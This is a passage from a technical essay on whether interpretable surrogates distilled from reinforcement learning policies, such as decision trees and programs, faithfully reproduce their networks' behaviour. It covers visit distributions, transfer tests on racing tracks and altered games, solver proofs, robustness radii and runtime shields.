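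To find where the surrogate might be unreliable, Zolman and colleagues also fitted 20 polynomials to different samples of the data and mapped where the polynomials disagreed. When the surrogate controlled the cylinder, it entered regions of high disagreement and then had difficulty returning to the network's usual cycle. Such a map can help identify states that the data barely cover, but it can miss errors about the network that all 20 polynomials share.

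### Different actions with the same effect

Policies can also choose different actions and behave in the same way. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, built an inverted pendulum with 100 numbered actions. Each action corresponds to a value of $x$ between 0 and $4\pi$ and applies a force of $3\sin x$. Several actions give about the same force because the sine function takes the same value at several points in this range. For example, $x=\pi/6$ and $x=5\pi/6$ both give 1.5. A surrogate could therefore choose a different action number from its teacher in almost every state, for an agreement rate close to zero, and still move the pendulum in nearly the same way.

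The surrogate calculates action probabilities from weighted sums of the inputs. It is trained both to match the teacher's probabilities and to choose actions that the teacher values highly. On the pendulum task, adding the second goal gave higher and more consistent returns than matching alone. The method deliberately puts less emphasis on copying the teacher where the choice of action matters little for the return.

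Similar returns can be hard to interpret, as a trading example from Dispoto and colleagues shows. The teacher, made of boosted decision trees rather than a neural network, decided when to buy or sell a financial asset. The surrogate reduced to a simple rule, which was to buy if there was more volume at the best buying price than at the best selling price, and to sell short if there was less. Dispoto and colleagues call the surrogate's profit satisfactory compared with the teacher's and conclude that the surrogate reveals the teacher's strategy.

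However, the rule is profitable on its own when trading costs nothing, and most of the teacher's inputs had high importance scores. The teacher may follow the rule, or it may earn similar profits in a more complicated way. Comparing individual trades would help determine which.

### Comparing the states that policies visit

A more direct test of behaviour is to count how often each policy visits each kind of state. Suppose we divide the cart-pole track into three zones and get these invented results from two policies that both score 200:

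| Position of the cart | Teacher | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Right | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is half the sum of these differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_s|P(s)-Q(s)|=\frac{0.3+0.6+0.3}{2}=0.6$$

The total variation distance is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no states in common. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) defines it equivalently as the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. In this example, that event is the cart being in the middle, which has a probability of 80% for the teacher and 20% for the surrogate.

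Total variation distance also helps explain why return is a weak test. Among all scoring rules that give each state between 0 and 1 point, the largest possible gap in average score between the two policies equals the total variation distance. A rule that gives 1 point in the middle zone and 0 elsewhere produces averages of 0.8 and 0.2, which is the maximum gap of 0.6. The cart-pole reward is the same in all three zones, so its gap is zero. A benchmark uses only one of these rules, and usually not one chosen to reveal differences between policies.

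Counting visits ignores their order. If one policy goes round a ring of three states clockwise and another goes anticlockwise, each spends a third of its time in every state. The total variation distance between their visit distributions is therefore zero, even though they choose different actions in every state. Comparing distributions over complete trajectories (whole sequences of observations and actions) avoids this problem. Yu treats two policies as equivalent only if these distributions are equal in every environment under consideration. Nobody could tell such policies apart by watching them in those environments, though the policies might still choose the same actions for different internal reasons.

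This stricter test is hard to apply to recorded data. With continuous states, two recorded trajectories are almost never identical, so even two batches from the same policy would appear to have a distance of 1. Grouping similar states into cells helps, but wide cells can hide real differences. One cell covering all leans below 12 degrees would hide the pendulum's limit cycle. Finite samples also differ by chance, so the distance between teacher and surrogate is best compared with the distance between two batches of the teacher's rollouts.

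Hussing and colleagues instead compare the policies' action probabilities in states the policies visit. For a surrogate and its teacher, one could draw half the states from each policy's rollouts. This comparison would detect the difference between going clockwise and anticlockwise, but it wouldn't show what the different actions lead to.

### Comparing runs from the same start

Running both policies from the same start shows where their differences lead, as in the cheetah and swing-up experiments, but only for the starts tested. We can learn little from fifteen similar starts about how a surrogate would respond if the pendulum began in a very different position.

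Differences in timing can also look like differences in behaviour. If two poles swing identically but half a cycle apart, they are at opposite ends of the swing at the same moment. A step-by-step comparison would show a large difference between them, while a count of visited states would show none. In some systems, tiny differences grow quickly, so even two runs of the teacher from almost the same start soon separate. The distance between such runs is a useful baseline for judging how far the surrogate departs from the teacher.

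### Showing people where two agents disagree

Long recordings are tedious to compare, and most of the footage may show no difference. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) presents an algorithm that picks out short clips of disagreements between two agents.

1. Let one agent, the leader, control the simulation. In each state, check which action the other agent would choose.
2. If the actions differ, save the state and let the other agent take over for a fixed number of steps.
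3. Go back to the saved state and let the leader continue.
4. After several episodes, swap the agents' roles and repeat, because the leader determines which states come up.

The algorithm then ranks the disagreements by how much the value of the final state differs between the two branches. It values a state by putting the two agents' estimates on a common scale and adding them. If one car overtakes on the left and another on the right, but both end up in the same position, the disagreement scores zero. The algorithm turns the top five disagreements, excluding near-duplicates, into video clips that show both agents at once.

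In one experiment, 74 people had to pick the better of two agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. Some saw disagreement clips, and the others saw a separate summary of each agent's most important decisions. Those who saw disagreement clips did significantly better for all three pairs of agents.

A second experiment asked 45 people to compare the driving styles of simulated cars. The disagreement clips had a significant advantage in only one comparison, mostly because the separate summary of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In another comparison, the five disagreement clips gave the wrong impression because they showed a car with no traffic in its lane. It drove fast and appeared not to prioritize keeping its distance, although its reward had trained it to do so.

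Both experiments compared separately trained agents. The method would need some changes to work on a distilled tree, which has no value estimates of its own. One could use the teacher's estimates for both policies, but ranking by value would then tend to hide differences that don't affect reward. If the pole is still upright after ten steps under both the network and the chattering tree, the two final states have almost the same value and the clip ranks near the bottom. Also, with continuous forces, nearly every state would count as a disagreement.

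A follow-up, *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), collects disagreements in the same way but compares the final states themselves. This comparison could show that the pole leans under one policy and stands straight under the other. The method still covers only states that the leader reaches in the simulated episodes. Amitai and Amir ran only ten episodes for each choice of leader, which is too few to catch rare disagreements.

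## Tests under changed conditions

So far, the teacher and surrogate have mostly run in the environment where the surrogate's training data were collected. Changing that environment, for example by using a new race track or removing an opponent, can take both policies into states that the data barely cover.

### A racing program that finishes where its network crashes

Verma and colleagues ran a test of this kind in The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS). Their teacher was a network that set the car's acceleration and steering from 29 sensor readings. They trained it on one track at a time with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions.

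Their method for finding a surrogate, neurally directed program search (NDPS), works as follows.

1. Let the network drive one lap, and record the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs that closely imitate those actions, race them, and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. Race the current program for a lap, and add its sensor readings to the data along with the actions the network would have taken.
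4. Among programs with a similar structure, pick the one whose outputs are closest to the network's on the recorded data.
5. Race this program. If the reward has gone up, go back to step 3. Otherwise stop and return the previous program.

NDPS uses closeness to the network to guide each step of the search, but it uses reward to choose where to start and which program to return. If step 4 finds a program that imitates the network better but gets less reward, NDPS discards it. Verma and colleagues state that they want the highest reward, not a perfect match. Step 3 counters compounding error as DAgger does, and without that step the search found no program that could complete a lap.

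The programs switch between PID controllers, standard feedback controllers that calculate an action from the gap between a sensor reading and a target, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change. The acceleration program that Verma and colleagues print uses only two of the 29 sensors. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and to 0.40 everywhere else.

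They trained networks and programs on two tracks and tested each on two others of comparable difficulty. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, or the distance at which the network crashed.

| Track | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54 | 1:02 |
| CG track 2 | crash after 1,608 m | 1:41 |
| E-Road | crash after 1,902 m | 1:52 |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:50 | 2:39 |
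| Alpine 2 | crash after 1,688 m | 3:17 |
| Ruudskogen | crash after 3,232 m | 3:20 |

The network is faster on both training tracks but finishes on none of the new ones, while the program finishes on all four.

In another test, Verma and colleagues kept the training tracks but randomly blocked readings from the engine-speed and track-position sensors, which they chose because the programs depend on them. With a 50% chance of blocked readings, the program drove 1,976 m on CG-Speedway-1 and 1,477 m on Aalborg before crashing, while the network drove 21 m and 71 m. At 90%, the program still drove at least 200 m on each track, and the network drove no more than 20 m.

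### Crash rates on the training tracks

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger comparison, with 25 training runs on each of five tracks. It introduces PROPEL, which starts from a simple hand-written controller. In each round, PROPEL trains a small neural correction to the current program, then distils the two together into a new program or tree. The teacher therefore never moves far from what the surrogate can express. NDPS and VIPER instead distil a finished network once.

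The table shows how many of the 25 runs ended in a crash on the training track.

| Track | Network | NDPS program | VIPER tree | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| E-Road | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Aalborg | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 17 | 17 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Alpine 2 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The NDPS programs and VIPER trees crashed exactly as often as the networks. The simplest explanation is that a surrogate failed whenever its network had failed to learn the track, but the researchers may also have counted every surrogate of a failed network as a crash. Either way, these results give no sign that distilling a network that can't drive its training track produces a surrogate that can, even though the earlier programs outlasted their networks on new tracks.

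The PROPEL policies crashed much less often than the DDPG network in this table, but that network isn't their teacher. The paper's tests on unfamiliar tracks also compare them with a DDPG network that isn't their teacher. These tests cover 20 pairs of a training track and a different test track. The PROPEL program finished at least half of its runs for 10 pairs, the PROPEL tree for 5 and the network for 2. These counts understate how well the network transfers, because most networks trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine 2 couldn't complete a lap even on the track they were trained on. Without the eight pairs that use those training tracks, the counts out of 12 are 5 for the program, 3 for the tree and 2 for the network.

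### What the program gets wrong about the network

A reader who took the NDPS program as an explanation of the network would predict that the network can complete a lap on all four new tracks, because the program does. The network completes a lap on none of them. In the blocked-sensor test, the program's reliance on engine speed and track position suggests that losing these readings would hurt, but its performance doesn't indicate that the network would crash within 100 metres.

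The program drives better than the network on these tracks, so it does not accurately describe how the network behaves there. The two already differed on the original track, Aalborg, where the program took 45% longer to complete a lap and its steering varied only about a quarter as much.

Finishing or crashing is a coarse measure of behaviour. Verma and colleagues give the length of Ruudskogen as 3,274 m in the 2019 paper, so the network in the earlier study came within about 40 m of a full lap on average. The program may have steered and accelerated much as the network did for most of that distance, or quite differently throughout. Neither paper reports how closely the two policies' actions matched on unfamiliar tracks. Feeding the sensor readings from the network's drive into the program and comparing the outputs would answer this. The program describes the network's ordinary driving but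 misses the error that caused the crash if the outputs match until just before it, and describes a different style of driving if they differ throughout.

### Speed as a rival explanation

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) suggests that programs in TORCS transfer to new tracks because they drive slowly, rather than because they are short and simple. A car that takes a familiar track at full speed is likely to run off an unfamiliar one at the first sharper bend.

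To test this, they trained networks with a reward that makes speed less attractive. The reward per step is

$$\beta V_x\cos\theta - |V_x\sin\theta| - V_x|d|$$

where $V_x$ is the car's forward speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the distance from the centre line. The original studies used $\beta = 1$, and the new networks used $\beta = 0.5$. For a car moving forwards, the formula equals

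$$V_x\left(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|\right)$$

so going faster raises the reward only while the bracket is positive. On the centre line, this holds up to an angle of 45 degrees with $\beta = 1$, but only up to about 27 degrees with $\beta = 0.5$. Likewise, a car that points straight along the track gains from speed only while $|d|$ is below $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore makes speed costly much sooner when the car drifts or turns.

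Thirteen of the 30 cautious networks trained on CG-Speedway-1 could complete that track, and four of the 15 trained on Aalborg could complete theirs. Rajabpour and colleagues tested only these 17 networks on new tracks.

| Training track | New track | Networks that finished | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 | 10 of 13 (76%) | 1:48 |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 9 of 13 (69%) | 1:54 |
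| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | 4 of 4 | 3:13 |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 4 of 4 | 2:46 |

The cautious networks all finished on both new tracks, and on Aalborg they lapped faster than the NDPS program, at 2:24 compared with 2:39. This is strong evidence that being a neural network does not by itself prevent a policy from transferring to these tracks.

The evidence that caution alone made the difference is weaker. Rajabpour and colleagues took the results for $\beta = 1$ from the 2018 paper instead of training those networks again, so other details of training may also have differed. The cautious networks were slower than the program on CG-Speedway-1 (1:17 compared with 1:02), yet some of them crashed on the new tracks and the program didn't. The program's form may therefore help, although its results come from only three training runs. If each run had a 69% chance of finishing E-Road, as the cautious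 networks did, all three would finish about a third of the time.

Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that the programs would stop transferring if a better search made them as fast as the original networks. PROPEL's results are compatible with this. Its hand-written starting controller took about four times as long as the network on G-Track and did not crash on any training track. PROPEL trees were faster than PROPEL programs on all five training tracks but finished on fewer new tracks. However, trees and programs differ in form as well as speed. VIPER trees would be a better test because they lapped within 10% of the network's time on three tracks, but nobody seems to have published results for them on new tracks.

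If the conjecture is right, the NDPS program finished its tracks because it failed to copy the network's speed. A program distilled from a cautious network might then finish the same tracks as its teacher and be a much better guide to that network's behavior. Rajabpour and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared programs and networks that were obtained separately.

Inputs can also affect transfer. In Karel, a grid world where an agent moves around and picks up markers, earlier researchers trained networks and programs on small grids and tested them on 100-by-100 grids. Networks given the whole grid scored almost zero on all five tasks at that size. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network only the cells around the agent, as the programs had, plus the agent's last action. It scored a perfect 1.00 on four of the five large tasks, while the programs did so on two. Surrogates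 often receive fewer inputs than their teachers, so when a surrogate transfers better, its inputs may be the reason.

The choice of measure can reverse a result, as it did in a test where cars had to leave a parking space that was tighter than in training. Two of 30 programs succeeded from all 100 starting positions, while none of the 15 networks did. Averaged over all runs, however, the networks succeeded slightly more often, in 18% of attempts compared with 16% for the programs.

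### Altered Atari games

Agents can fail even when a change makes the task easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of agents on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games, which they made by overwriting values in each game's memory. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still. Every kind of agent scored markedly lower on the variations than on the originals. The smallest drop, 20% overall, was for SCoBots, agents that reason about objects and their relations instead of raw pixels.

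In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a network that easily beats this opponent but can't return the ball once the opponent is hidden. A map of the parts of the screen that influence the network had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer could reasonably have concluded that the network was aiming the ball past its opponent.

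These studies didn't compare surrogates with their own teachers, but they suggest a test for the Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues. If someone hid the opponent without changing how the ball moves, the tree would respond to each state as before, because the opponent's paddle isn't among its inputs. But the teacher might lose badly if it uses that paddle to infer the ball's height, and inspecting the tree wouldn't reveal why.

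A surrogate can also have the right inputs and still fit the wrong rule. The same 2024 paper describes an experiment with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end. In the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" lead to the same place, so a surrogate with the first rule could match such an agent almost perfectly there but mispredict its behavior when the coin is moved.

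### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar text

The racing and Atari studies measure success, not agreement with the original policy. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) measures agreement directly, by testing whether a simplified model and its original make the same prediction on unfamiliar inputs. Its models are small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that predict the next symbol in a sequence.

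One set of transformers learned to close brackets in the right order from training data with 20 types of brackets, nested at most 10 deep. A transformer's attention mechanism compares lists of numbers to determine which earlier symbols matter for the next prediction. Friedman and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 training sequences to simplify these lists in the second of the model's two layers. They either kept only the few directions in which the lists vary most or replaced each list with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.

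With only four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. The four remaining directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. Those features are enough for familiar arrangements, but the original relies on finer distinctions in new ones.

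Another simplification made the model attend only to the single best-matching earlier symbol. The simplified model agreed well with the original except on brackets nested deeper than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Unlike the previous simplification, this one would lead someone who relied on it to overestimate the original, as with the racing program.

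Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger transformers trained on Java functions. Agreement with the original model was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it did not drop on Java functions with deeper nesting. The largest gap came from simplifying a component that appears to copy words from earlier in the text. When the next character belonged to a repeated word and the original predicted it correctly, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language.

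The percentages don't carry over to decision trees. Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time and left the rest of the network intact, whereas a distilled tree replaces the whole network, which probably makes the tree more likely to go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They also fixed their test sequences in advance, so errors couldn't compound as they can for a policy. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) found that even in an unchanged environment, a distilled game policy agreed with its teacher on 98.4% of the teacher's states but less often during its own play.

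For both transformers and policies, data that don't distinguish between two rules can't determine which one the simplification will follow. Friedman and colleagues suggest that adding unfamiliar examples to the fitting data may help, but they warn that a simplification could still drop features that are weak in the original yet important for new cases.

### Changes that nobody tested

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes many kinds of change. Its examples for a grid world include starting the agent on a different side, making the obstacles move, and changing the rewards. It also includes changes to what the agent observes and to how the policy runs, such as rounding the network's outputs. A surrogate fitted to the original network may not describe the rounded version, even if the environment is unchanged.

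The racing studies covered new tracks and faulty sensors, but not, for example, a heavier car or a wet road. Success on a new track is weak evidence of success under those conditions. Changes can also interact, so a surrogate that matches its teacher on a new track and, separately, with a faulty sensor may fail to match it with both at once.

Changing the reward changes only the policies' scores, as long as the reward isn't one of their inputs. Neither policy is still learning, so both act exactly as before. The test takes little computation because one can rescore the same rollouts. For instance, a penalty for rapid changes of force would lower the score of the chattering pendulum tree more than that of the smoothly balancing network it imitates.

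Some conditions may also be new to the surrogate but familiar to the network. Dmitruka fitted the power-grid surrogates only to states with a maximum line load above 0.85, so that calm states wouldn't take up most of the training data. If the network also controls the grid at lower loads, those states are outside the surrogate's training data. A test that only makes the grid more stressed would not cover them.

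One new track where the network crashes and the program finishes proves that the two policies differ, but proving that they behave alike is much harder. Suppose both had finished all four new tracks in the 2018 study, and those tracks were a random sample of all the tracks that matter. The policies could still have different outcomes on up to 53% of that larger set, at 95% confidence. With 30 tracks, the limit would be about 10%. Researchers don't usually pick tracks at random, and Verma and colleagues chose theirs to be about as difficult as the training tracks. Searching for states where the policies differ avoids relying on a fixed set of tracks, but it requires some way to decide where to look.

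## Searches for disagreement, adversarial inputs and formal proofs

For a small tree in a simple environment, a program called a solver can check every case, while simulation checks only the cases that someone runs. Given the tree, the rules of the environment and a property that should hold, the solver either finds a state that breaks the property or proves that there is none.

### A losing start in toy Pong

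Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified version of Pong, because they had no equations of motion for the Atari game. The agent moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom edge of a screen 30 units wide and 20 units high. A ball bounces off the paddle, the sides and the top without losing speed, and the agent loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. The state consists of the ball's two coordinates, its two velocity components and the paddle's position.

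The teacher network kept the ball in play for the maximum of 250 steps in all 50 test rollouts. VIPER distilled it into a 31-node tree that also played perfectly. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that the tree can never lose.

A game can go on forever, but the proof only has to cover one descent of the ball. After each hit, the ball rises to the top of the screen and comes down again, so every later descent begins in the upper half, just as the first one does. The ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so a trip down and back up takes at most 40 steps. If the ball hasn't started moving up by then, the paddle has missed it. The solver therefore searches for a game with these features:

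- At step 0, the ball is in the upper half of the screen and moving down.
- Each later state follows from the one before, according to the rules of the game and the action the tree chooses.
- The ball never moves up in steps 1 to 40.

The ball moves in a straight line between bounces, and each leaf of the tree has one fixed action, so within any one region of the state space the next state is a linear function of the current one. Linear inequalities define the borders between regions. The solver Z3 can decide whether any numbers satisfy the equations and inequalities that describe a losing game. Any solution is an example of such a game, and if there is no solution, the tree can't lose from any of the infinitely many starting states.

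Z3 found a game that the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The tree's perfect test scores did not rule out this failure. If the tree played 50 rollouts from random starts, as the network may have done, a perfect score would establish with 95% confidence only that it loses from fewer than about 6% of starts.

Bastani and colleagues report in a footnote that the network does not lose in this way, so the counterexample proves that the two policies differ. Someone who used the tree to explain the network would wrongly expect the network to be weak near the edge. The researchers add that they can't tell whether the network has other counterexamples of its own. It may lose from starts where the tree wins, and searching the tree would not find those starts.

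They repaired the system in two ways. First, they found a region where the tree's action was clearly bad and added a test at the top of the tree to pick a safer action there. Separately, they kept the original tree and made the paddle 9 units long. With either repair, the solver proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses.

Neither repair was meant to make the tree a better copy of the network. Bastani and colleagues don't report whether the network would choose the safer action they added. The longer paddle changes the game but not the tree's decisions, so the tree still handles the ball near the edge differently from the network, though it no longer loses as a result.

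A proof also covers only what its formula describes. For cart-pole, Z3 proved that a tree with one test and two leaves keeps the pole up from any start within 0.05 of zero, but only for the first 10 steps of a 200-step run and with a linear approximation of the equations of motion.

### How far an input must move to change the action

An adversarial input is an input altered slightly to change a policy's output. The robustness radius measures how large the alteration has to be. For a policy $\pi$ and a state $s_0$, it is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which changing each state variable by at most $\varepsilon$ never changes the action.

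For a tree, the radius is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action:

$$\varepsilon(s_0;\pi)=\min_{\ell:\,a_\ell\neq\pi(s_0)}\;\min_{s\in \ell}\;\max_i\,|s_i-s_{0,i}|$$

where $a_\ell$ is the action of leaf $\ell$, and $s\in\ell$ means that the tree sends state $s$ to that leaf. As an invented example, take a state with an angle of 1 and a velocity of 3, in which the tree pushes right. One "push left" leaf requires an angle of at most −2 and a velocity of at most 5. The angle has to change by 3 and the velocity is already low enough, so the distance to this leaf is 3. Another "push left" leaf requires an angle of at most 0.5 and a velocity of at most 1. The necessary changes are 0.5 and 2, and since an adversary can make both at once, the distance is the larger of them, 2. If the tree has no other "push left" leaves, the radius is 2.

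Bastani and colleagues computed these distances by solving one small optimization problem per leaf. For their 769-node Atari Pong tree, this took just under 3 seconds per state, and the distances in five random states ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. For the much larger DAgger tree with the same score, it took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

Bastani and colleagues then ran Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, on a network in the same five states. Four of the runs took between 12 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Reluplex also found the radius only to within 0.1, while the method for trees was accurate to 0.00001. This is good evidence that trees are easier to check, but the network tested was not the tree's teacher. The teacher takes images as input, so they trained a separate network on the tree's own inputs. The tree's radii therefore do not measure how large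 a change the teacher can withstand.

Even if a tree and its teacher had the same inputs, the tree's radius would be a poor estimate of the teacher's. A tree with a single leaf has an infinite radius in every state, whatever network it imitates. More detailed trees can also overestimate the radius. In the earlier example, the teacher's decision boundary is the diagonal of a unit square, and a 16-leaf tree approximates it with a staircase. At the point 0.26 across and 0.42 up, both push right. The teacher's radius there is 0.08, because moving 0.08 right and 0.08 down reaches the diagonal. The tree's radius is about 0.11, the distance to its nearest "push left" leaf. If an adversary shifts the point 0.09 right and 0.09 down, the teacher pushes left but the tree still pushes right, so someone relying on the tree would consider the network safe from this attack.

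The radius also depends on units. The same $\varepsilon$ limits changes in position, velocity and acceleration, so measuring one on a different scale changes the result. In Pong, a radius of 0.5 may allow only a trivial change in the ball's position but a large change in its velocity.

### Changes to an image that leave the tree's input alone

The Atari Pong tree takes as input a few numbers about the ball and the paddle, which a separate procedure $g$ extracts from the screen. For an image $x$, the tree's action is $\hat\pi(g(x))$ and the teacher's is $\pi^*(x)$. If an adversary slightly changes the brightness of some pixels without moving the ball or the paddle, the new image $x'$ satisfies $g(x')=g(x)$, so the tree chooses the same action for both images.

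If the change makes the teacher choose a different action, the tree disagrees with the teacher on at least one of the two images. More leaves or training data would not help, just as they would not help with the opponent's paddle, which the tree's inputs also leave out. A proof that the tree is robust to every small change in the ball's position would give no evidence about changes to pixels. The adversary might also fool the extraction procedure, but this would be a weakness of $g$, which the tree would not reveal either.

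Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to use extracted numbers in safety-critical systems, since most proofs need a model of the environment that uses such numbers anyway. That is a good argument for a tree that replaces the network, but not for one meant to explain it.

### Eighteen properties of drone trees

Proofs about surrogates are most useful if the proven properties also hold for the original networks. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) tested whether they do for drone policies. In its main setting, five simulated drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and exchange messages to find and capture three targets. Each drone's network was distilled into a decision tree.

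Trees that used only the 14 numbers in a drone's raw observations agreed with the networks on 78.2% of held-out pairs. The researchers then designed 50 candidate features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received from neighbours. With these features, agreement rose to 97.9%. Part of the increase probably comes from the messages, which the networks also use but the raw observations don't contain.

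The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with a finite number of states. They checked 18 properties, each with a required probability, such as a chance of collision of at most 1% per episode. The tree model met 16 of the requirements, including all five safety requirements. It failed the other two because it captured all the targets only 43.8% of the time, below the required 50%, and did not divide roles between the drones often enough.

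The researchers checked whether the results also hold for the original networks by simulating those networks for 10,000 episodes. They report the comparison for six of the 18 properties.

| Property | Tree model | Networks | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| A drone violates the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Drones always keep the minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
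| Drones capture at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| Drones capture all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |
| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

The tree model and the networks differ by at most 0.6 percentage points on the three safety properties in the table. The comparison leaves out the other two safety properties, which concern deadlock and staying connected. A difference in percentage points can also make rare events look better matched than they are. The gap for collisions is only 0.1 points, but the tree model collides one and a half times as often as the networks.

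The researchers state that the safety differences lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but every difference in their table is larger than the margin of error given for it, so the differences are probably real, if small. The 48.2% is also hard to reconcile with the 73.8% success rate they report for the same networks, unless success requires less than capturing all three targets.

In all six rows, the networks do better than the tree model. This is reassuring, but the method doesn't guarantee it, because the study's worst-case bound is too loose to be informative. The PRISM model also differs from the trees. It replaces the tree's action with a random one about 6% of the time, to represent leaves that don't match the network perfectly, and it uses 1,000 recorded rollouts to estimate how neighbouring drones move. The researchers explicitly make no claim that their estimates are conservative.

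The evidence about the networks comes entirely from simulating them. A collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 episodes means about 20 collisions, which one could have counted without distilling any trees. The proof does not change how accurately the simulation estimates the networks' collision rate, and the estimate has the usual limits of sampling. The simulation started the drones at random positions, so neither it nor the PRISM results cover, for example, drones that start in a tight cluster. The comparison adds a measurement of how well a few properties of these particular trees carried over to these networks.

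### A verified program that overrides the network

Another approach keeps the network in control and uses a verified surrogate to stop it when necessary. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, fitted short programs to neural controllers. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, the program was a single formula:

$$a=-12.05\,\eta-5.87\,\omega$$

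where $a$ is the control action, $\eta$ the angle from upright and $\omega$ the angular velocity.

To prove that a program is safe, researchers look for an invariant, which is a region of states that contains every possible starting state and no unsafe state. From any state in the region, the program's action must also lead to a state in the region. The system then never becomes unsafe under the program's control, however long it runs.

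If they can't find an invariant for all starting states, they repeatedly halve the size of the set around one start until the proof succeeds. They then fit another formula for a start that is still uncovered, and continue until the formulas together cover every start. They call each uncovered start a counterexample, but unlike the losing start in toy Pong, it may be safe and only lack a proof so far.

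Zhu and colleagues point out that a safety proof for the program doesn't automatically apply to the network, because the network may do things the program doesn't capture. They therefore use the program and its invariant as a shield at each step.

1. Take the action the network proposes and predict the next state from the equations of motion.
2. If that state is inside the invariant, carry out the network's action.
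3. Otherwise, carry out the program's action.

The combined system always stays inside the invariant, provided that the equations are accurate enough. The proof covers the network and shield together, and the network alone may still be unsafe. In one test, the pendulum's angle had to stay within 30 degrees and its angular velocity within 30 degrees per second. Over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, the network alone entered the unsafe region 41 times. With the shield it never did, and the shield overrode 414 of 5 million decisions, or about 0.008%.

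The shield checks only whether the network's action would take the system out of the invariant, not whether it matches the program's action, so the lack of overrides in the other 99.992% doesn't show that the two agree. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, so near the upright position even a push in the wrong direction leaves the pendulum well inside the invariant, and the shield doesn't intervene. The network could do the opposite of what the program would do for many steps without being overridden.

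Results from other tasks confirm that behaviour can differ even when there are few overrides. Each row of the table again covers 5 million decisions. The last two columns give the average number of steps the system takes to reach a steady state.

| Task | Safety failures without shield | Overrides with shield | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
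| Data-centre cooling | 0 | 0 | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Platoon of four cars | 8 | 8 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

In the data-centre task, where the controller keeps three server racks cool, the shield never intervened, so the network acted as it would have without one. The network settled almost three times as fast as the program. The shield also never intervened in six other tasks, and the program took longer to settle than the network in each.

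Every override reveals a disagreement, because the program's action would have kept the system inside the invariant and the network's would not. The number of disagreements is therefore at least the number of overrides. The number of overrides also depends on the invariant. In a separate pendulum test, a more flexible formula for the invariant reduced overrides from 40,542 to 30,787, apparently because it allowed a larger region.

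An override may block a safe decision, because a state outside the invariant can still be safe. For the oscillator, Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of overrides prevented an unsafe decision. They attribute the rest to the way they fitted the program, which rewards closeness to the network but heavily penalizes unsafe states. When a network makes many unsafe decisions, the penalty pushes the program away from it, which makes the program a better shield but a less accurate description of the network.

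### Checking a surrogate against its network

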